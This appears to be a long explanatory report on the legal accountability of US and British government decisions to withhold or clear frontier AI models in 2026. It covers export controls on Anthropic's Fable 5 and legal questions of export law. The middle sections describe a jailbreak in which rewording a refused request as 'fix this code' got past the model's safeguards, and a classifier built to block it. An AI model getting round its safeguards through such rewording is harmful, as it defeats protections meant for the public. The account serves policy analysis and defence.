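# Legal accountability of government decisions to withhold or clear AI models after safety evaluations

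## What does it mean for a government to gate an AI model, and to answer for it?

Government scientists in the United States and Britain now test many of the most advanced AI models before their developers release them. Officials sometimes use the results to ask for a delay, to limit who gets access, or to let a release go ahead. A gate is any point at which a government can stop, delay or limit a model's release, by formal order or by request. Officials make a withholding decision when they do any of these, and a clearance decision when they let the release go ahead. They can clear a model by silence, if the tests end, nobody objects, and the developer releases it on the planned date.

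To answer for such a decision in law, officials must be able to show someone outside their office, usually a judge, which law gave them the power, what evidence they had and why they made the decision. If they cannot, the judge can undo it.

Governments have long made similar decisions about other things, such as restaurant permits. A city health inspector measures refrigerator temperatures and swabs the counters, the department reads the inspector's notes and grants or refuses the permit, and an owner who is refused can go to court. The law provides for each step. For AI models, only some of these steps exist, and the people who evaluate a model are mostly not the people who could block its release.

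### From a test to a release

The process starts with a safety evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or of how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the filters, refusals and access limits that a developer places around a model. Testers may check whether the model can break into computer systems or help somebody acquire a weapon, and whether a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, works against it. The government conceded in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of Britain's testing body, that evaluations may miss the limits of a model's capabilities and may fail to prove that safeguards work. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the testers at the AI Security Institute, describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot. If the developer later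 changes the safeguards, the product on sale is somewhat different from the one tested.

Developers frequently give US government testers versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This is a sensible way to measure raw capability, but an alarming result from such a version does not show what an ordinary customer could do with the released one.

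Next, someone has to turn the scores into a finding by setting a threshold and comparing the results with it. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, provides for this step to be done in secret. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", the order's term for an advanced model to which its voluntary review applies. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same official sets and applies the standard, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. She proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, while the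 agencies keep the final decision.

The finding then has to reach a decision-maker, and it may not. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation in Britain does not guarantee any action when government testers and the company disagree about a model's safety. Officials can also act on a finding they have misread, or without any finding.

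Even a well-founded decision may not have the effect officials intended. A developer may ignore a request, or the effect may go far beyond what officials ordered. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using a model called Fable 5. Its developer, Anthropic, could not sort users by nationality, so it switched the model off worldwide. The law firm HSF Kramer describes the episode in a note to clients.

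### Who tests, and who can stop a release

In the United States, the main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. New agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, so that every major US developer took part, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Participation was voluntary, and Congress had not passed a law making the center permanent. NIST describes the results as information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". An Associated Press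 story of November 30, 2026, published by WSOC-TV as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, gives the center a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's.

That counterpart, the AI Security Institute, dates from November 2023. According to its founding paper, the institute is not a regulator, will not certify any system as "safe" and holds no responsibility for release decisions. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute has no legal power to compel access to models and relies on the developers' goodwill.

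Events in September 2026 showed how much the institute's testing depends on that goodwill. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic gave no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1. Reports emerged later that month that the White House had asked both companies to keep further new models from British testers until US authorities had examined them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In October, a British minister announced that the institute was testing the latest generation again, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He added that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The White House's informal request had apparently determined whether the British government could run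 its tests at all.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, combines the two roles. The Commission says the office evaluates general-purpose models and enforces the rules on them. Since August 2, 2026, its powers have ranged from demanding information to having a model withdrawn. The same office can therefore make a finding and decide how to act on it. But it may also punish a company based on a test it ran itself, so Liu's complaint about the NSA applies here too, to some extent.

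CAISI and the British institute test models at the developers' invitation. They can point out problems, which the developers often fix, but neither can block a model's release. The US officials who could try to block one work elsewhere in the government, chiefly in the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports.

### Four kinds of gate

The lightest gate is a voluntary test backed by an informal request. Executive Order 14409 provides for developers to give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected "trusted partners", and it expressly bars reading its terms as authority for mandatory licensing. Companies that decline to take part face no penalty. However, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that these companies may be worse placed to win government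 contracts, get federal cybersecurity resources or become trusted partners. The administration can also request more than the framework covers, as it reportedly did in June 2026 when it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. If a company agrees to such a request, a court has little to review, because there may be no document and the company can always say that it chose freely.

An order to one company is binding and quick. The US Commerce Department can already issue one through an is-informed letter, which tells a company that a specified export now needs a licence. Officials don't have to write a general rule or consult anyone else in the industry, which makes the letter attractive in an emergency but hard for other companies to predict. The letter names its recipient and puts the order in writing, so there is something to challenge.

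Under a statutory licence, the law forbids release until an agency approves. Restaurants are licensed this way, and legislatures usually attach published criteria, a deadline and an appeal. Neither the US order nor British law requires such a licence for frontier models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group, wants something close to one, with a British regulator able to compel access and set conditions for public release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). If officials do nothing, a model is released or stays available under the other gates, but under a licence it must wait unless the statute provides for deemed clearance, which allows release if the government misses its deadline.

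Finally, a government can have the power to restrict a model already on the market, as the European Commission now does. Officials who wait until then have evidence from real use, which no laboratory test supplies. But some people may already have been harmed, and recalls don't work for every product. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, anyone can keep a copy. The Commons committee lists weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

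In practice these gates reinforce one another. HSF Kramer doubts how voluntary the US review can be now that the government has shown it will impose export controls at short notice. The doubt seems fair, because developers have more reason to agree to a request from a government that has recently issued an order.

### Two ways to be wrong

Wrongful withholding means holding back a model that was safe enough. Wrongful clearance means letting out one that was not.

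A wrongful withholding first harms the developer, which loses sales and time, and then its customers. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the US government in June 2026 after its Canadian teams lost access to Anthropic's models. Withholding also harms a less visible group, the people the model would have protected. The White House order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might use covered frontier models for cyber defence. If the government delays a model by a month, these operators spend that month looking for holes in their systems without its help.

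A wrongful clearance harms people who never dealt with the developer. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Parliament that AI tools had enabled it. Investigators had not yet determined who was responsible. A claimant locked out of the service has no practical way to trace the failure to a particular model, let alone to the official who cleared it. The risk may be growing. The British institute wrote that month that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be enough for substantially more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

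Courts will hear far more complaints about wrongful withholding than about wrongful clearance, because withholding tends to harm an identifiable party with lawyers, while the victims of clearance are scattered and many do not know that they are victims. It is harder to say whether officials therefore favour clearance, since an official who clears a model that criminals later use can expect an inquiry, which is a reason to withhold.

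### Five legal terms in a restaurant

Suppose the health department refuses the restaurant its permit because a swab showed salmonella, and the owner believes the lab mixed up the samples.

*Judicial review* is a court's examination of whether a government decision was lawful. The judge checks whether the department had the power to refuse, followed the required procedure and had a rational basis in the evidence. She does not reassess the model's safety herself, so she can uphold a mistaken refusal or overturn a correct one.

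*Standing* is the stake in a dispute that a person must show before a court will hear the case. The restaurant's owner plainly has it. A regular customer who misses the food probably does not, and perhaps a neighbour who fears that the department has let another dirty kitchen open does not either.

*Standard of review* is how closely a court examines the decision-maker's findings and reasoning. A deferential judge asks only whether a reasonable department could have relied on the swab, while a stricter one reads the laboratory's paperwork and reaches her own conclusion.

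The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence must be before a decision-maker treats a fact as established. One city might refuse permits on reasonable suspicion of contamination, while another might refuse them only if contamination is more likely than not. The same swab result could therefore justify a refusal in the first city but not in the second.

The *burden of proof* determines which side loses when the evidence is not convincing enough. Suppose a restaurant needs the health department's approval to open, and a sample from its kitchen is lost. The application fails if the owner must show that the kitchen is clean, but the restaurant opens if the department must show that it is dirty. This rule probably matters more for AI models than for kitchens, because testers so often cannot determine whether a model is safe.

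### Six questions for any gate

How far a gate answers to law depends on six things, and a gate may do well on some and badly on others.

1. What power does it rest on? It may be a statute, a contract with the developer, or nothing more than the government's ability to ask.

2. What reasons do officials give, and to whom? The US administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 and had still not published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November it declined to produce key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

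3. What evidence is on record? US courts normally judge an agency on the administrative record, the body of evidence that was before it when it decided. Somebody has to have kept one. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, so outsiders lost sight of even the civilian test results.

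4. Who may challenge the decision? Candidates include the developer, its customers, its competitors and people whom a released model might harm. Executive Order 14409 contains the usual clause that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so a challenger must find a footing in some other law.

5. Who reviews it, and how closely? The reviewer may be a court, a tribunal, a more senior official or nobody, and judges tend to defer on national security and on technical prediction, both of which are present here.

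6. What remedy follows, and how fast? A court may cancel a decision, send it back for officials to take again, or suspend it while the case goes on. Speed may count for more than the choice among these. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted from June 12 to June 30, 2026, and few lawsuits reach judgment in eighteen days.

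## How did the US government hold back AI models in 2026?

Six weeks before it imposed export controls on Anthropic, the Trump administration opposed the company's plan to widen access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic had given selected partners early access so that they could strengthen their defences before the technology spread, and it then proposed to let in more organisations. Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* reports that an administration official said on April 29 that the White House opposed this. Officials reportedly worried, among other things, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the extra companies without hindering the government's own use of the model, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).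 A safety evaluation could not have settled that concern, which was about the government's access as a customer.

Anthropic and the government were already in court. In February, Trump had told the government to stop using Anthropic's technology, after Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The dispute was over the use of its models in autonomous weapons. Many people see the events of June as a continuation of that dispute, but the administration denies this.

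### A voluntary order

On May 5 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the centre access to major new models before and after release, but made no provision for telling the public about the results, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

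The White House was meanwhile drafting an executive order, which Trump planned to sign on May 21 with technology executives present. He cancelled the event because he disliked the text, telling reporters he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead, PBS reported. Under the draft, the government would have asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before public release. Companies had argued that this would slow them down, and the final version reduced the maximum to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

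Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, giving agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model still in development counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. In the text the White House issued, the 30 days come before release to those partners, which may happen well before public release. Press reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

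In his order, Trump let the security agencies decide through a classified process which models count as covered frontier models, and he expressly stated that the order created no mandatory licensing or preclearance. But a general clause near the end preserves every power that departments already hold under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require a licence.

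### Three days on the market

Anthropic released two models on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, as the company explains in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards around its cyber abilities. Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work. (Neither is the Mythos Preview of April, although some accounts run the two Mythos models together.)

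In the weeks before the launch, US government testers, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified the government of the launch date several times and heard no objection. If that is right, officials had cleared Fable 5 by not objecting, and they reversed themselves within three days.

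US officials acted after hearing from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Fortune (2026), citing two sources familiar with Amazon, reported that the company promptly told Anthropic and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the finding on June 11, during a White House call arranged for another purpose. Other accounts date Jassy's conversation to June 12 or say he raised only broad concerns about frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, later declined to confirm to Congress that Jassy had raised any concerns. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he testified, according to S&P Global (2026). "It was based on our evaluation of the risks."

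About 24 hours of talks followed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took part, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on Reuters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the problem was narrow and specific.

The 90-minute deadline that officials reportedly gave Anthropic came from a telephone call, not the written order. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and said the company had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but gave no further details. The deadline passed, and Anthropic received the written order at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

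### What the letter required

The order was a letter from Lutnick to Amodei. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to obtain an individual licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick expressly included deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States that the law treats as exports. Anthropic's foreign employees therefore needed a licence to work on the company's models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but not why the restrictions were necessary. Bloomberg first made the text public on June 16.

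Lutnick cited two legal authorities: a statutory provision on interim controls for emerging technologies and a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether either covers online access to a model, and by June 18 members of the House had asked the department the same question in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

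Although the order on its face concerned only foreigners, officials may well have intended it to make Anthropic switch both models off for everyone, as the company did. When Amodei told Lutnick that evening that the order meant the company could not have the model out, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to people familiar with the call cited by the Wall Street Journal. The blogger thezvi quotes the exchange in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

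The alleged bypass concerned Fable's safeguards, but Lutnick's letter also covered Mythos 5, so the vetted defenders in Project Glasswing lost access to it along with everyone else. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said the halt would cut short an early period in which companies were learning to use such models for security. Britain asked for an exemption for its citizens and companies, and the administration reportedly refused.

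Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter, the kind Lutnick sent, does not require their formal consent. When asked whether his own bureau had analysed the models, Kessler said CAISI was the part of the department that makes such assessments. His reported answers do not show whether CAISI had assessed the Amazon finding before June 12.

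### Two accounts of the jailbreak

On June 13, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side in a post on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, but Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic had fixed the problem. He denied any link to the earlier disputes. He also rejected the company's claim that the jailbreak was minor, arguing that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. His account, which Tom's Hardware covered at length, is second-hand. He presented it as what he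 believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

On June 12 Anthropic described the same finding as a narrow trick in which someone gave Fable a particular body of code and asked it to fix whatever was wrong. The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It thought that withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people on these grounds was disproportionate, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt all new releases.

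By June 30 Anthropic had also acknowledged that, in one case, Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But when the company gave eight other models the same task, all of them produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. Anthropic called the episode a borderline case. Fable's safeguards deliberately refuse many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and in Anthropic's view the Amazon technique had bypassed the safeguards only within that margin.

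The only outsider known to have read the Amazon report is Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Anthropic gave her the report, so she was not an appointed referee. She wrote that the researchers had taken open-source code with known flaws, added some code with deliberately planted flaws, and asked several models to review it for security issues, which Fable refused to do. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the repairs. An attacker could in theory use this method on someone else's program by comparing the original with the repaired version to find the flaw. Moussouris did not think this should ever have led to export controls.

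The two accounts are fairly compatible on the facts. Fable refused a request in one wording but carried out much the same task in another, so a safeguard failed, though the output was ordinary. Sacks treats the failure itself as the danger, regardless of the first output, while Anthropic judges it by what an attacker would gain.

Anthropic's evidence shows that the examples in the report gave an attacker nothing new, but it leaves open whether the same wording could have extracted something worse from Fable on a harder target, which someone in Sacks's position would want to know. The blogger thezvi, who thinks the government's case was empty, proposed an experiment that would have settled this. Someone would use Fable and the "fix this code" method to attack real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found an exploitable flaw that weaker models could not. The attacker would not know where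 the flaw was, and the results would be compared with attempts using the weaker models. He expected Fable to offer no advantage. He also thought that Anthropic should have taken the model down when asked and argued afterwards.

Sacks did not mention another possible reason. Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak, and The Verge later traced the concern to a brief incident some weeks earlier. If the suspicion did play a part, fixing the jailbreak could not have resolved it, and Anthropic was responding to only some of the government's reasons for acting.

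### What changed before the controls came off

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. Over the next two weeks, the company worked with the government and Amazon on the report and trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. According to Anthropic, the new classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags more innocent requests, so programmers get more refusals during routine coding and debugging.

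Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had every reason to report a favourable verdict, and CAISI had by then received instructions to stop publishing its assessments. If the report is accurate, the government's own testers considered even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, so the quality of the safeguards alone does not explain why Fable had to stay off the market until Anthropic added to them.

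Lutnick loosened the controls in two steps. On June 26 he wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress", that his department had evaluated the risk of the models being diverted to the wrong users, and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic could now supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and its own foreign employees could use it again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under control, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense only if officials were reassured by knowing who the users were.

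A June 30 letter ended the licence requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

At the same time, Anthropic committed to giving designated officials expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It also said it would tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publishing them, set up teams to work on government priorities, and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and Anthropic presented all of it as voluntary. But in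 the June 26 letter, Lutnick had listed a promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" among his reasons for easing the controls. An outsider cannot tell how much the decision depended on a better classifier, which addresses the jailbreak finding, and how much on computing time for government researchers, which does not.

### GPT-5.6: a request was enough

The day after the Anthropic letter, an administration official told Axios that no other company's model had reached Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. A person familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, and officials slowed the launch without sending a letter.

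OpenAI showed officials what the model could do before the launch, and the government asked it to begin with a limited release. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that it would start with a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Officials reportedly approved these partners one by one. OpenAI's wording is milder and could also mean that it only sent the government a list. The company called the arrangement a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases", and made clear that it did not consider such reviews sustainable.

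OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the limited launch. Fable had been unavailable for about nineteen days. The request and the order backed by criminal penalties had fairly similar effects on ordinary customers, but only the order led to a lawsuit, which the legal technology company Legion filed on June 23.

Kessler was open about how the two methods support each other. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

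### The framework nobody has published

A White House official said the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline but gave no details of its content, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 3 that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would begin to use it.

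Officials briefed companies the next day. People who spoke to Semafor for *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand. They expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. Outsiders know little about the framework beyond that expectation and the outline in the June order. They do not know what score makes a model "covered", or what officials may ask for if a result worries them. A smaller developer that missed the briefing would have had to decide whether to take part without being able to read the procedure.

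The first known use came within weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted its new model, Astra, for review, and he called the process "productive". The public learned of the review because he chose to mention it. CBS News noted on September 10 that neither the government nor a company has to publish a result or disclose that a review took place. By then, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had written to the White House asking it to release the framework. In November the administration was still withholding key documents from the nonprofit that had sued for them.

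## Did the government have the legal power to hold them back?

Congress gave the executive its main power over civilian exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses that power through the Export Administration Regulations, which define an export and specify who needs a licence. Lutnick's letter of June 12 had to comply with the Act and the regulations, and also with the First Amendment if a model or the text it produces counts as speech. Lawyers have mostly argued about whether the provisions he cited permit an order covering every foreigner in the world, and whether a foreigner who types a question into Fable receives an export.

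### The provisions Lutnick cited

The regulation cited in the letter, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, concerns foreign military intelligence. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows the bureau to tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an "unacceptable risk" that they will reach a military-intelligence project or organisation in certain countries. The countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few others, such as Iran and North Korea. The organisations are the intelligence branches of armed forces, such as Russia's GRU.

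Lutnick repeated the "unacceptable risk" wording, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, but he required a licence for any foreign person anywhere. He did not explain how letting a Canadian lawyer use Fable to summarise a contract, for example, might help a GRU officer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of regulation odd and notes that he identified no military-intelligence use that the models made possible. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked him for the factual basis.

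The government's best answer is that the regulation also covers diversion, the risk that a harmless-looking buyer will pass an item on. An intelligence officer in Moscow can open an account by posing as a lawyer in Toronto. Even the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, points out that a commercial virtual private network easily disguises a user's location. Lutnick referred to "diversion risks" when he loosened the controls on June 26, Axios reported. This argument supports a wider order than one limited to Russian and Chinese addresses. But it does little to explain why Anthropic needed a licence for its own foreign employees, whom it knew by name, and it would justify the same letter for almost any online product that a spy might find useful.

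The statute cited in the letter, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), has no list of countries. It lets the Secretary control emerging technologies and gives "informing a person that a license is required" as an example of an interim control, which is what Lutnick did. However, the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, agencies identify technologies together. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would work. They must also give the public a chance to comment.

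Nobody has pointed to such a process for Fable or Mythos, and Kessler testified that no interagency review preceded the letter. Congress made interim controls a quick way to restrict a technology that agencies have identified, and it did not excuse them from identifying it. An official could reasonably object that interim controls exist for emergencies and would be useless if a public consultation had to come first, but the statute's wording does not support an exception.

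Lutnick may have cited both provisions because the regulation requires no public consultation and the statute has no list of countries. A court would probably want the order to meet all the conditions of at least one provision.

### The weights

Both provisions apply to exports, so the case depends mainly on what counts as one. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, or a deemed export, which covers only technology and source code. For an AI model, the thing exported might be the weights, the use of the model, or its answers.

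The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export law most clearly fits the weights, since they are the technology itself. A Biden-era rule briefly put weights on the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The rescission does not settle whether the government could restrict the weights, because the military-intelligence regulation applies to items whether or not they are on the list.

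But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, which stay on the company's servers. An order limited to the weights would therefore have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein observes that these included some of the researchers who might have fixed the problem.

Even for employees, the law is slightly uncertain. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but not object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Weights are billions of numbers that no human can read, so they look more like object code. A foreign engineer in San Francisco could arguably work with them without a licence if they count as software, but not if they count as technology. According to the Harvard Law Review, direct access to weights is probably a release of technology. Emailing the weights to Toronto would be an export even if they count as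 object code, because the exclusion does not cover sending object code abroad.

### Access to the model

The order affected ordinary users most, but the government's position is much weaker in their case. Technology is "released" when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in an oral or written exchange. Fable's users send questions and get answers without seeing the weights, architecture or code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chat with a model as a release.

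In a 2014 advisory opinion on a closely related question, BIS had also concluded that "there is no export of software" when customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits this opinion with allowing the online software industry to grow without treating each customer interaction as a possible export. The firm also warns that such opinions depend on their facts, and the bureau did not have frontier AI in mind in 2014. But BIS still held the same general view in January 2026, when Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) reported that it did not consider cloud computing services to be exports.

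The government could argue that the regulations describe only the part of its power that BIS has chosen to use, and the regulations contain a sentence to that effect. But the emerging-technology statute requires the Secretary to act "under the Export Administration Regulations", so an official who wants a broader meaning of "export" would ordinarily have to amend the regulations first.

Another possible argument rests on distillation, in which someone asks a model many questions and uses the answers to train a rival. On this view, access is a slow way of taking the model. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this, so it could hardly deny that distillation happens. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with effort, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. That exclusion doesn't apply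 to foreigners abroad, so the reply is weaker for them than for foreigners in the United States. But even a distiller abroad receives answers and uses them to build a different model. The risk of distillation is a good reason to restrict bulk querying by suspicious accounts, but not to class a single question about a contract as an export.

BIS's December 2024 rule on software keys may be more useful to the government. A company that needs a licence to export a program now also needs one to export the key that lets a customer use it. A login for Fable arguably does the same job as a key. But the rule appears to assume that the customer already has the software, since it refers to the "initial export" of a program together with its key. The government's argument would be untested, but it would at least be based on the rule's text.

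If access is not an export, Anthropic may have done much more than Lutnick's order required. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser whom Gizmodo quotes, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". Anthropic had little reason to test that reading because it faced the threat of criminal penalties.

### The answers

The government has a stronger argument if it relies on what the model writes. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items. If Fable gave a user instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, the instructions might themselves be technology, and the user would undoubtedly have received them. Rozenshtein considers this an arguable basis for controls on dangerous outputs.

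This basis is narrow, however. Most answers contain no such information. The regulations also exclude information that is already public, and Anthropic says the flaws it was shown were already known. The letter named the models but did not describe any forbidden output. To justify banning every answer, the government would have to show that Fable's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous ones. That question goes back to the Amazon finding, on which the two sides never agreed. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) quotes Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel on a more basic problem. They say export rules suit "discrete transfers of static information between known parties", while a model constantly writes new text for strangers.

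### Had Anthropic already published Fable?

The export regulations don't cover unclassified software once someone has published it, which means making it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Software offered through a subscription open to anyone counts as published. Harvard Law Review describes this exclusion as a plausible argument for Anthropic, which had put Fable on general sale. Mythos 5 would not qualify, because only selected partners could use it.

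It is hard to call Fable published, because Anthropic never gave the public a copy of it. But the government can make that point only by distinguishing between using software and receiving it, and that distinction undermines its claim that Anthropic exported Fable to its users.

### The bill to close the gap

Five months before the letter, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. It would apply when a foreign person accesses a controlled item through a network and the Secretary finds that the item's use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House during the debate that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins, Senator Dave McCormick,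 who introduced the Senate version, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train AI models on American chips remotely.

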